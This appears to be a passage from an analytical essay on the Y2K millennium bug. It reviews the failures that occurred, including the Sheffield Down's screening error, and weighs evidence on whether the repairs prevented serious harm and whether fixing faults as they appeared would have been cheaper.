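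The length of the failure is disputed. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the satellites were all but blind for nearly three days. The Pentagon's spokesman said the outage lasted only a few hours before a backup was in place, and that it was the only significant Y2K breakdown among several thousand repaired systems (Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*). At a briefing he called the newspaper's story "wrong" (Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000)). Thomas gives an account that would reconcile the two, in which data was lost completely for two and a half hours and then only trickled in for several days.

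Most of the other midnight failures were much milder. In Greece about 30,000 cash registers, roughly a tenth of the country's total, printed receipts dated 1900 but otherwise worked. In Hong Kong all 18 police breath-testing instruments stopped giving results, and repairs took up to ten days. In South Korea about 900 families lost heating in their flats.

Nuclear power stations also had faults, but claims about them need care. Thomas includes "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in a list of reported problems and names four countries. The official lists describe something smaller:

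| Country | What the official lists record |
|---|---|
| Spain | A calculation fault at one plant and trouble entering restricted areas at another, which staff fixed within two hours; no problems at the other seven |
| Japan | Faults in weather monitoring at the Shika plant, a substation failure at the Onagawa plant, and problems with data systems and detectors at Tokyo Electric Power |
| United States | Minor faults at seven plants, none in safety systems |
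| Ukraine | A system failure at a nuclear plant that cut power generation by 45% |

The Ukrainian entry is the closest to a shutdown, but it is a single line in the Senate committee's unverified list, and the Cooperation Center's list has no entry for Ukraine. Both lists miss many small faults, but 15 reactor shutdowns would have been hard to overlook, especially in Japan, where reporting was strict. Perhaps someone counted the plants that reported any fault, and someone else later repeated that number as a count of shutdowns.

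### The Sheffield screening error

By far the most harmful known failure came to light only in May, after both the Center and the Senate committee had closed. A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield tested pregnant women's blood for nine hospitals and estimated each woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Chozos's University of Glasgow thesis, *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, reconstructs what happened from the report of a 2001 inquiry.

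The laboratory's 12-year-old program took the known risk of Down's syndrome for the mother's age at delivery and adjusted it for the levels of certain substances in her blood. Most screening centers set the cut-off for high risk somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. They offered women above it amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the baby that causes a miscarriage in about 1 case in 200. From January 2000 the program used the wrong age for the mother, and women at high risk were classed as low risk. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reports the case of a 32-year-old whose risk the laboratory had put at 1 in 570 when it was actually 1 in 150.

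In mid-January a nurse at another hospital telephoned the laboratory because too few high-risk results were coming back. She soon had firmer evidence, when an older woman's result came back as low risk even though the service counted everyone over 35 as high risk by default. The laboratory officer who heard about this asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K, was told everything was fine, and did not record the complaint. In April and May a midwife at a different hospital rang several times with the same concern and finally wrote a letter. The laboratory had also neglected to carry out an audit requested in April. When the results did reach the head of department's desk on 18 May, he didn't realize what they were.

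The fault became obvious by accident. On 17 May, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth, one of which was wrong by a couple of years. The officer who had dealt with the earlier complaints entered the new dates, but the calculated risk did not change. This suggests the program was no longer using the mother's age properly, if at all. A week later, the man who maintained the software found and fixed the defect within 37 minutes of logging in.

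The laboratory had tested about 4,000 women in the meantime. Between 150 and 158 of them, depending on the source, wrongly got a low-risk result, and two of those women had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* says that four others gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, while Chozos says two. Both rely on the same inquiry, so one is presumably mistaken. The inquiry blamed overconfidence after years of good results. When the numbers looked odd, staff assumed that the mix of women had changed. The Y2K test made this worse by giving the laboratory a reason to dismiss the first good evidence of a fault.

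Thomas instead says that a health visitor raised the alarm after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. That can't be right, because the affected women were still between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the error became public at the end of May.

### The leap day and day 366

Some programs with the wrong leap-year rule failed on 29 February. About 4,000 payment terminals in New Zealand could not authenticate transactions properly. Montreal's tax system read the date as 1 March 1900 and miscalculated interest on late payments, so the city had to switch it off the day before taxes were due. At Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, the kerbside baggage program rejected the date, and passengers had to queue at the ordinary check-in desks.

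All 29 of Norway's new Signatur trains failed to start on the morning of 31 December 2000. It was day 366 of the year, and the smelters had stopped on the same day of the year in 1996. Engineers got the trains moving by setting the trains' clocks back a month.

### Missed defects, bad repairs and coincidences

Most of the failures with a known cause were defects that nobody had repaired. Some owners knew about the problem. The Ekibastuz-2 power station in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its computers, so its staff controlled 250 devices in each generating unit by hand. Other owners had not installed an available repair. CyberCash, an American maker of payment software, had offered merchants a free upgrade during 1999, and those who ignored it risked charging customers twice for the same purchase.

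Other owners had good reason to think their systems were safe. Sheffield's program had been tested for Y2K problems, and a hospital in Sri Lanka had a supplier's certificate for its only portable heart monitor. At the rollover, the monitor's date went back to 1994. When staff set it to 2000, it changed to 2094, and they could no longer use the part that analyzed recordings.

Repairs caused a smaller group of failures. Besides the satellite station, the Senate committee lists a Florida county that sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changes meant as Y2K fixes. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government pages of Milwaukee's directory because its updated software had filled them with errors. Thomas describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills after a hasty software replacement. It ran out of money, and the state government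 had to rescue it. Such failures often appear when the new software goes into use, so they need not all happen on the same date.

Some of the listed failures were probably coincidences. Power cuts and telephone faults happen every week, and in January 2000 people were looking for them. The Senate list includes a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a three-hour loss of long-distance calls in Montana, with no evidence that a date error caused either.

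Some dialysis machines are harder to classify as Y2K failures. On 3 January the Cooperation Center issued a worldwide warning that their automatic disinfection might fail, which could pass infections between patients. It later said that nobody had reported an injury. On 4 January Britain told the other coordinators that its dialysis problem appeared to be unrelated to Y2K. But Nextgov's draft list describes a British safety notice about machines that could display the wrong date and might then fail to disinfect themselves, which sounds like a date fault.

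### Why the failures did not spread

Many failures harmed other organizations, but usually only those that dealt directly with the faulty system. Sheffield's error affected nine hospitals. A fault at one bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health program for older people. One Medicare contractor received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099 and sent them back, which stopped the bad data from spreading.

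Two reports describe what may have been longer chains of failures. The Senate committee lists "cascading failures" in transmission lines around four places in Pakistan, and Thomas mentions a pumping station at Yumurtalik, in Turkey, that shut down and cut off oil supplies to Istanbul. Neither report gives a detailed cause, and the Cooperation Center's list includes neither event. Transmission lines can overload one another after an ordinary fault, so the Pakistani failures may have been unrelated to the date.

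No large cascade followed, partly because far fewer machines failed than people had feared. Around the start of 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests late that year suggested 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. A British government report put the number of embedded systems worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. With that total, a 2% failure rate would mean 140 million failures, and a 0.001% rate would mean 70,000.

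The timing also helped, because the first of January was a Saturday and a public holiday. Many organizations had extra technicians on duty. When the instruments that report runway visibility at British airfields shut down at 4 a.m., nobody was flying. Elsewhere, staff could often do the work by hand until somebody fixed the computer. A radio station in Namibia scheduled its advertisements manually, and an aluminium plant in Venezuela kept running in manual mode after its temperature monitoring failed.

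Thomas gives two further reasons. The largest companies sat in the main supply chains and had given priority to their own systems and their links with others. He also thinks that systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared and had enough spare capacity to absorb a failure. The second reason is hard to check because few large suppliers failed for long enough to show how their customers would have managed without them.

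## Did the repairs prevent serious harm?

The year 2000 may have started quietly because repairs saved the large systems, or because most of those systems were never in much danger. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, held the first view, as did Thomas and the US Senate committee. The Australian economist John Quiggin held the second. It is hard to choose between them because successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. But as Quiggin points out in *The Y2K scare* (2004), the people in charge could always credit a lack of trouble to their own work.

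The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the repairs with different alternatives. In an interview in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, but argues that owners could have waited for faults to appear in all but "a few mission-critical systems". If the stock exchange's computers were among those few, both men could be right.

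A precaution can be sensible and still prevent very little. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the effort justified, but it relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, when forecasters expected far more embedded chips to fail than tests later suggested. The testimony and research are a good defence of the decision to make repairs, but they are weak evidence of how much harm the repairs prevented.

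### What the tests found

The most direct evidence for prevention comes from tests in which somebody set a clock forward and a machine failed. Thomas collected the best-known cases:

| System | What the test found | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear reactor, mid-1998 | The computers could not recognize 1 January 2000 and shut the reactor down | Second-hand, with no name for the plant or its owner |
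| Rapier anti-aircraft missile, Britain | A fault in the equipment that activates the missiles would have left the system unable to fire | Second-hand, citing an admission by the Ministry of Defence |
| Chrysler's Sterling Heights car plant, mid-1997 | The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks failed | A statement by Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, in a 1999 report by the International Y2K Cooperation Center |
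| Kraft's industrial controllers | 83 of 832 used dates, and about 3 of those were faulty | Company figures in the same 1999 report |
| BP Exploration's oil platforms | One error would have caused significant disruption | BP's remark to consultants, with no description of the error |
| US Coast Guard | Errors would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection | A one-line summary |

None of these accounts is a test report. The Chrysler story is the best sourced, because a named chairman was describing an embarrassing day at his own company. But both it and the Kraft figures come from the Cooperation Center report, which wrongly places a New Zealand smelter in Western Australia, so their details may also contain errors.

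The tests are better evidence that defects existed than that those defects would have done great harm. A reactor that shuts itself down fails safely, although its owner loses the electricity. Quiggin says engineers normally design critical equipment to fail safely, such as level-crossing gates that drop when the power fails. Somebody could presumably have forced open the gates at Chrysler. The Rapier fault would have mattered only in an air attack. The Coast Guard errors look the most dangerous, because a ship that loses its steering may hit something before anyone can fix it, but they are also the least well documented.

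Kraft's figures are the most useful because they include the controllers that passed. About 3 in 832 were faulty, or roughly 0.4%. If a plant had 100 controllers, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. At Kraft, one such fault could stop a production line and force the company to destroy the food on it. In practice, controllers of the same model share faults, so more plants would have no failures than this calculation implies, and the affected plants would have several at once.

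The largest count of defects comes from the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), which reports that the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It also reports that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, but it is unclear whether these are shares of the 30,000 or the 1,700. If they are shares of the 1,700, about 600 critical systems needed repairs. Some of those repairs may have prevented only minor faults, such as a wrong date on a printout.

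The review estimates the harm in one case. A failure of the Inland Revenue's main tax systems would have reduced the government's daily cash flow by £10–15 million. The department collected about £180 billion a year, or nearly £500 million a day, so the immediate loss would have been 2–3% of its daily revenue. According to the review, the effect would have been much greater if the failure had continued.

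### What large organizations expected

Managers of large organizations were sure their systems would have stopped without the repairs. Bob Hammersley, a senior IT manager at the supermarket Sainsbury's, said the tills and important parts of the supply chain "would have stopped dead" (Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*). Koskinen cited estimates that about 60% of Los Angeles County's "intelligent systems" would have stopped, leaving the county unable to pay benefits or its own staff. The American Bankers Association said banks would have miscalculated balances and failed to process direct deposits.

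These people had all supervised or promoted the repairs, and they stated their conclusions without giving the test results behind them. Thomas, who sold Y2K services, concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, partly for profit. He adds that some exaggeration was needed to get attention for a real problem.

Better evidence comes from Anderson (1999), who was on the whole a sceptic. In *The Millennium Bug*, he recalls running communications security at a British bank in 1986, when the bank was moving its customer accounts to an American software package that stored years as two digits. His boss worked out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and eventually ordinary current accounts. Senior managers refused to change course, and the boss resigned. The bank later spent a fortune on the problem, because it had altered the package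 so heavily that it could not install the corrected version without first removing most of its own changes.

This is one man's recollection, but it is persuasive because it dates from about a decade before there was much of a market for Y2K repairs, and because the order of failures follows from the arithmetic. Banks had to do date calculations every day, whereas most factory controllers never used a date.

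### The defects that everyone missed

Robin Guenier, who ran the British awareness body Taskforce 2000 and had spent years warning about the bug, makes one of the best arguments that the danger was smaller than feared. In *Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky*, Guenier (2000) defends the repairs as a kind of fire insurance. But he finds it hard to believe that every organization finished on time and missed nothing important, because large projects never go that well. Since few major problems followed, he allows that the bug may have been a smaller threat than it seemed.

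The Y2K errors that repairers missed can indicate how harmful the ones they fixed would have been. By the General Accounting Office's rule of thumb, 10–20% of software errors survive formal testing. If most Y2K errors had been disastrous, the surviving ones should have caused many disasters. Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001) reports that Y2K managers at a conference in late January 2000 classed 80% of the failures as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions to a service and 4% as significant interruptions. If those failures were typical, about 4% of the failures that the repairs prevented would have been serious.

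The errors that owners missed were probably not typical. Owners repaired their critical systems first, so the remaining errors were more likely to be in unimportant ones. Managers are also more likely to remember and report a serious failure than a trivial one, which creates some bias the other way. The number of failures matters too, since ten times as many in the same week could do far more than ten times the harm. A supplier that can help 50 customers in a day may be overwhelmed by 500. The argument is still strong evidence against the worst predictions, but it can't rule out a lot of ordinary disruption.

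Quiggin makes a similar argument from the failures of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000. By that estimate, 2000 should have had about twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. Anderson had also noticed that several predicted trouble dates, including 180 and 90 days before 2000, passed "without even a ripple".

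But his old bank's deposit software would have failed on those dates if the bank had not repaired it. By 1999 many large organizations had been making repairs for several years. The fact that they had few failures that year is a reason to think they could have stopped then, as Quiggin says, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had never started.

### Anderson's survey of Cambridge

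The most detailed sceptical evidence is Anderson's study of his own university, Cambridge, dated 11 December 1999. The university was a federation of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, with about 7,000 staff, over 15,000 students and a turnover of £300 million a year. Anderson treated it as a broad sample of small and medium-sized organizations. The colleges worked much like hotels, the medical departments treated patients, the physicists and engineers ran particle accelerators and gas turbines, and one unit flew aircraft to take photographs.

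Anderson had been more worried earlier. In 1996, he bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because he feared the bug. At a university seminar in July 1998, he put the chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, at about 5%. He gave 15% to lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities, 60% to indirect harm from business failures abroad, and the remaining 20% to no measurable damage to the economy.

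After the seminar, each department listed its systems and marked the critical ones. Staff tested these directly or, where a test was impossible or risky, asked the supplier. The results came back in early 1999. Most systems had no problem, and Anderson sorted the faulty ones into five classes:

1. Most of the faulty systems would work again once somebody reset the date. The bulk of these were PCs.
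2. Some had faults that did not matter to their users. A 24-hour heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors kept only the report they wrote from it.
3. A few were instruments that researchers had built for themselves, so a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
4. Some would have failed without a patch, but the suppliers had delivered one in time. All the affected major equipment, such as nuclear magnetic resonance scanners, was in this class.
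5. Some would fail and had no patch, so the departments replaced them. The most expensive were several scintillation counters, which measure radioactivity. The others included two door-access systems and three intruder alarms.

Departments had to replace some systems, but Anderson found none that would have caused a catastrophe if everyone had overlooked it until the new year. If an electronic door system failed, for example, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

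The most worrying case was the central accounting system. The university had planned to replace it, but the project ran into trouble and staff patched the old system instead. That left several departments with faulty systems of their own, which they had expected the new one to replace. They could get by with two copies of the old software, one for orders placed in 1999 and one for those placed in 2000. As a last resort they could write cheques by hand, and Anderson's laboratory needed only 200–300 a month. Anderson concluded that if Cambridge had done nothing about Y2K, it "would not have been much worse off", and that a small business owner who ignored the bug was probably acting rationally.

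The survey has weaknesses. Anderson doesn't say how many systems were in each class, and he was writing three weeks before the date, so he was predicting what the faults would do. The departments' reports also contained mistakes. One listed two instruments of the same model, the first as compliant and the second as waiting for a call from the manufacturer. But most of the errors he identified exaggerated the problem. One department asked for a staffroom microwave oven, and others asked to replace PCs that only needed a new date.

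A more serious weakness is that Anderson set aside the scanners and other major equipment because their makers had supplied patches anyway. He thinks the makers did this to avoid being sued by customers. That pressure existed only because other people were taking the bug seriously. His survey is good evidence that Cambridge could have ignored Y2K while everyone else worked on it, but Cambridge might have fared much worse if its suppliers had ignored it too.

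### Countries and firms that did little

The sceptics' best-known argument is that some places did very little and suffered no serious harm. In the late 1990s, Anderson found that large British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Since they used similar equipment, he reasoned that at least one group had to be wrong.

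Quiggin's main example is Italy, a rich country with widespread computer use, which had only minor faults even though its official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999. With months to go, the committee's head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 20% of Italians thought the bug was a serious problem. Quiggin remarks that the other 80% were correct. When the Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions in Italy and Spain, an analyst at the Giga Information Group told Computerworld that it was "ridiculous" to think the two countries were suddenly ready. In November 1999, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year.

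However, Italy had done much more repair work than its government's late start suggested. IDC roughly estimated that Italy spent about half as much per telephone line as the United States, and repair prices had fallen enough that a late starter could do a similar amount of work for that money.

Some of the largest Italian companies had started well before the committee met. The electricity company Enel and the oil and gas company Eni were already well advanced in adapting their systems at the end of 1998, according to a government questionnaire described by ARERA, the Italian energy regulator. Telecom Italia sent out a bill for the first two months of 1900, but said afterwards that it had upgraded all its software (The Irish Times' *Telecom Italia bills for 1900*).

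Umpleby reports that when Italy's national coordinator began asking the main utilities about their progress, they told him, "It's been fixed." International companies had been helping their Italian suppliers prepare, and apparently nobody had told the government. The committee's progress was a poor measure of the country's repairs in any case, since a bill in the Italian Senate describes the committee's tasks as raising awareness and finding out how far other organizations had got.

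Russia and Ukraine had also done more than Quiggin suggests when he says that Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. Umpleby writes that the monitoring systems of Russian and Ukrainian nuclear reactors were still not ready in spring 1999, and that American and European organizations then helped local engineers repair essential equipment. Automatic controls at some coal, oil and gas power stations also had faults, so staff ran the plants by hand. The Senate committee adds that many organizations abroad turned their clocks back. This is a very cheap remedy. A computer set to 1972, for example, has the right weekdays and leap day for 2000.

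Anderson and The Conversation both name South Korea as a country that did little, but neither gives a figure. Bulgaria is the clearest low spender, since it came last in IDC's figures. IDC's John Gantz used Bulgaria, Russia and Vietnam to estimate how the United States, Britain and Sweden would have fared with less preparation, and concluded that they had spent too much (Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*). Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Barton that this logic was flawed because Bulgaria, Russia and Vietnam depended much less on technology.

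Comparing firms within a country avoids that objection. Anderson noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million on the bug, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. By June 1999 independent engineers had given the entire British water industry the government's best rating for readiness. If the northern company did not increase its spending after Anderson's comparison, its cheaper programme must have satisfied the engineers, and his local company probably spent far more than it needed to. The two companies may, however, have differed in ways he could not see.

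The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from small firms. Many did nothing, and none of the official reports describes widespread serious failures among them. But this doesn't show that large firms could have safely skipped repairs too, because companies chose how much to spend. The US Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) expected each firm to weigh the cost of repairs against its own risk. A firm with two PCs and a paper ledger had much less reason to act than a bank, so the firms that did least were mostly those with the least to lose.

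### Fewer computers and unreported failures

Logan's reply to IDC is convincing for poor countries. Koskinen explained that many of their power and telephone systems used analog equipment, with gauges instead of digital displays, and so didn't use dates. Quiggin accepts this argument for countries with few computers but calls it absurd for Italy. He also argues that countries somewhat behind the United States should have had the worst trouble, because they relied on old mainframes and programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

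His argument is sound for old software, which contained most of the two-digit years. But some old equipment was safe because it had no software. A country with analog power stations and a few old mainframes might have had fewer serious faults than the United States. Testing this would require knowing how automated each country was, but the Senate committee admitted that little was known about automation in other countries' electricity and telephone systems.

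Another reply is that countries and companies hid their failures. The committee found that 32 countries, including Germany, Brazil and Britain, had reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. National incident counts are therefore almost useless for comparing countries that spent heavily on repairs with those that spent little.

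Quiggin uses this reply to support his own argument. The President's Council had said that over 70% of companies had Y2K faults before 2000 and that the public was unaware of virtually all of them. To Quiggin, this shows that most firms could repair such faults as they appeared without harming anyone. He is probably right about faults that staff could see, but faults that silently gave wrong answers could continue unnoticed, as when the Sheffield laboratory gave pregnant women false results for months. In a place with less scrutiny, nobody might have connected such an error with the date.

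### Repairs that crossed borders

The strongest objection to the comparison is that repairs in one country also protected others. The Conversation argues that companies released Y2K patches worldwide, so people who did not prepare benefited from the work of those who did.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 machines with a serious Y2K defect. International suppliers made 900 of them, and local programmers wrote the software for the other 100. The first country demands patches from the suppliers, installs them and repairs its local programs. The second does nothing itself, but the suppliers' engineers install the same patches there during routine maintenance. On 1 January the first country has no failures and the second has 100.

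If nobody anywhere had made repairs, each country would have had 1,000 failures. A simple comparison of the two countries would suggest that the first country's entire effort prevented 100, which is too low by a factor of ten. The error grows as more of the repairs also reach the second country.

Suppose instead that the 900 imported machines never had a defect. The first country still has no failures and the second still has 100, even though the repairs prevented ten times as much harm in the earlier case. So better counts of failures in Italy or Bulgaria could not settle the argument on their own. Researchers would also need to know which machines had been defective and who had repaired them.

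There is good evidence that such spillovers occurred. Umpleby reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the supervisory control systems that balance loads in power networks, water supplies and pipelines. A correction from one of them could therefore reach customers in many countries. Knowledge spread too. Shell ran training seminars abroad and shared information about vulnerable systems. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before concluding that lifts had no problem, and after that nobody else needed to repeat the work. In mid-1999, the US chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the systems at risk in chemical plants and how to fix them.

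The first of Quiggin's two answers is that "piggybacking" on other people's work doesn't fit the official story, in which everyone had to check huge numbers of individual devices. That is a fair criticism of what officials were saying in 1998, but it is less of a problem for the spillover argument, since people learned from the early testing that most devices didn't need checking.

His second answer is that if waiting worked for Italy, Australia should have waited too. This might have been good advice for Australia, but it would not have worked if every country had followed it, because somebody had to test the lifts and press the suppliers for patches. Koskinen believed that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the large banks would never have finished.

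The size of the spillover probably varied a great deal. It was large for standard equipment, because one manufacturer could correct thousands of identical machines, and much smaller for programs that an organization had written for itself. Bill Mundt, who worked for a group that monitored the readiness of international banks, said that each bank relied on "home-grown" programs that ready-made patches could not fix. A bank could still get better tools from others, but its own staff had to find and correct the errors.

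### Banks, factories and small offices

The repairs to large financial systems very probably prevented serious harm. These programs used dates constantly, and their errors follow directly from the arithmetic. Their owners had to repair most of the code themselves, so spillovers can't explain why the systems kept working. There is no group of unrepaired large banks to compare them with. Banking and market regulators worked together internationally, and Guenier knew of no organization that had examined the problem and decided to do nothing.

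How bad the harm would have been is less certain. Anderson recalls that an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate, in the City of London, destroyed the computers of hundreds of firms in the early 1990s. Some banks could not reach their data for days, yet he found no report of a firm going out of business. That is encouraging, but those firms could buy new machines and go back to software that worked. After a date failure, a new machine would run the same faulty program, and many other organizations would be looking for programmers in the same week. In December 1999, Anderson still worried about a large bank failing. A stronger bank usually takes over a failing one, but this is much harder if the failing bank's computers don't work.

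In factories and utilities, the repairs prevented some expensive stoppages, but there is little evidence that they prevented national disasters. Officials still disagreed about this after the date had passed. Bill Richardson, the US energy secretary, said that millions of Americans could have lost heat and power. Bruce McConnell, who directed the Cooperation Center, said that utilities in most countries used digital computers mainly for management information. Failures in these computers could "gum up the works" without cutting off service.

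Test results mostly support McConnell. Koskinen explained that the chips in airport runway lights did not use the date, although the system that controlled the lights did. The Senate committee thought that telephone billing was more at risk than the dial tone. American and European aviation authorities tested aircraft in 1997 and found no date faults that affected safety in flight, though they found problems in ground systems. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center was certain that many financial and business systems would have stopped without repairs, but it said that "failure" in equipment with embedded processors often meant only a loss of correct information. There may still have been serious exceptions, such as the faults in ships' steering that the Coast Guard reportedly found.

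The repairs made little difference to most small offices. A wrong date on a PC was easy to notice and quick to correct, and many small firms could do their accounts by hand for a few days. But some small organizations ran specialized software that affected many other people. The Sheffield laboratory was one of them, and no one could have told from its size how much harm its program could do.

### What evidence would settle it

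The best evidence would have been tests in 1999 of a random sample of unrepaired systems with their clocks set forward. Investigators would have recorded whether each system failed, what its failure would have stopped, and how long a repair would have taken. They would also have needed to know how many other organizations would have wanted the same supplier's help on the same day. Kraft's tests come closest because the company counted the working controllers as well as the faulty ones, but the tests cover only one company and don't include repair times.

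Large organizations must have collected much of this information as they worked, but Anderson complained that many refused to share their findings. In February 1999, the Senate committee compared relying on companies' own reports to "letting students grade their own tests". Quiggin found that no serious evaluation was done after the event.

Suppliers' service records could help measure the spillovers. If a manufacturer sold the same control system in Italy, Bulgaria and the United States, its records could show which customers received the patch by the end of 1999 and who paid for the work. Customers without the patch would be the unrepaired group that the national comparisons lack.

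Researchers may still be able to test what would have happened without repairs, by running any surviving unrepaired copies of 1990s accounting packages and controller programs on old or simulated machines with the date set to 2000. They could then count how many stopped, gave wrong answers or kept working. It would be harder to find out how quickly staff at the time would have noticed the faults and worked around them.

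## Would it have been cheaper to fix things as they broke?

Organizations leave most software faults alone until they cause trouble and then repair them, a policy called fix on failure. Quiggin argues that this would have been cheaper for Y2K in nearly every system, and that by early 1999 there was enough evidence to adopt it.

Quiggin argues that because software has always had bugs, people have learned to work around them, and they usually keep an independent backup where they can't tolerate a failure. Programmers knew that date calculations often go wrong, so competent ones avoided relying on them for anything critical. Every leap year since the early 1960s had presumably produced wrong dates, yet staff had corrected them so quietly that the public never heard about them. He also argues that changing an embedded device's battery resets its date, so a device that couldn't work without the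 right date would have failed long before 2000.

The smelter at Tiwai Point is an exception, because its control program did depend on the day of the year. The stoppage ruined five smelting cells, which gives an idea of what fix on failure can cost. Correcting the formula in advance would have cost almost nothing, if anybody had known it was wrong.

### What a quiet 1999 could prove

Quiggin argued that the absence of critical failures in 1999 suggested there would be none in 2000. This argument depends on Gartner's forecast that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999.

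Gartner gave several versions of this forecast. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) puts 25% of errors in 1999, 10% in the two weeks after 1 January, 55% throughout 2000 and 15% in 2001. These add up to 105%, or 95% if the 55% includes the 10%. Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) also puts 25% before 2000. But Computerworld's *Y2K effects last throughout 2000* (1999) puts 25% in the last quarter of 1999 alone. The share before 2000 is therefore a rough guess, and Quiggin's 35% is at the high end.

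Even if 35% of critical failures were expected in 1999, a year without any is weaker evidence than he suggests. Suppose the failures are independent and λ of them are expected in total, so that 0.35λ are expected in 1999. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, the chance of seeing none that year is e^(−0.35λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 8.6. Seeing no failures in 1999 is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with up to about 8.6 expected failures in total, 5.6 of them after 1999. If only 25% were expected in 1999, these limits would rise to about 12 and 9.

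The same point holds for a smaller total. If three critical failures were expected in all, there would be about a 35% chance of none in 1999, but still an 86% chance of at least one in 2000.

The argument is much stronger against predictions of general collapse. If 100 critical failures had been coming, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would have been less than one in a thousand trillion. But this calculation assumes that the failures of 1999 were a fair sample of those to come, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

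The systems at risk in 1999 were mostly those that handle future dates. Gartner expected trouble in July, when six-month forecasts would reach 2000, and again in October, when quarterly forecasts would. A controller that reads only the current date would not encounter the year 2000 until it began. Lou Marcoccio, a research director at Gartner, made this point at an October 1998 hearing, printed in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). He expected most of the faulty embedded chips to fail within eight seconds of midnight. Almost none of those chips' failures were due in 1999, so a quiet year was no evidence that they would keep working.

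Marcoccio also provided the better evidence about embedded chips. He expected only 1 in 100,000 to fail, while others were publicizing rates of 10% or 20%. This supports Quiggin's claim that reassuring evidence was available early. But synchronized failure was still a danger, since even that rate meant many thousands of failures at about the same moment.

Quiggin adds in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that many organizations began their financial year 2000 in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. This is a better test because it includes some unrepaired systems, but it is only a partial one, since most transactions those systems handled that summer would still have carried 1999 dates.

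Systems also failed in 1999. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) reports a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini, which found that 75% of the largest US companies had already had a date failure. The most common were financial miscalculation or loss, followed by interruptions to processing. More than a third of the companies had problems with customer service or supplies. According to CNNfn's *Y2K bug rears its ugly head* (1999), taxi meters in Singapore went dark on New Year's Day 1999, and some in Sweden began charging far too little a few hours later.

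Gartner's definition of a critical failure included a considerable loss of revenue, so some of these cases might qualify. If the true count for 1999 was two instead of zero, Quiggin's method would predict about four in 2000. But three-quarters of the largest companies had failures and kept trading, as he would expect if fixing systems when they fail usually works.

The Poisson calculation also treats failures as independent. A defect shared by many machines counts as one event, however many of them it stops. So an upper limit of 5.6 events could still mean thousands of failed machines.

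### A queue for repairs

Repairing in advance requires checking every system that might be faulty, while fix on failure means paying only for those that fail, but paying more for each. Marcoccio put the cost of recovering from one critical failure at $20,000 to $3.5 million. About 3 of Kraft's 832 controllers were faulty. At that rate, if a faulty controller costs $20,000 when it fails, checking every controller is worth up to about $72 each. If it costs $3.5 million, the limit is about $12,600. The better policy could therefore differ between owners of the same equipment, depending on what a failure would cost them.

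This comparison assumes that each failure costs the same whether one firm has it or a thousand have it at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each need a two-day repair and 20 crews can do the work. If the failures are spread evenly over a year, two or three firms call each day and about five crews are busy at any time, so few firms wait. If all the firms fail on the same day, the crews can finish only 20 repairs every two days.

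| When the firms fail | Longest time out of action | Average time out of action | Working days lost by all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over a year | About 2 days | About 2 days | About 2,000 |
| 100 on one day, the rest spread out | About 10 days | About 2.4 days | About 2,400 |
| All on one day | 100 days | 51 days | 51,000 |

The crews do the same amount of work in each case, so the repair bill doesn't change. But when all the firms fail together, they lose about 25 times as many working days. A manager who estimates the cost of waiting from past breakdowns will underestimate it, because those breakdowns happened one at a time.

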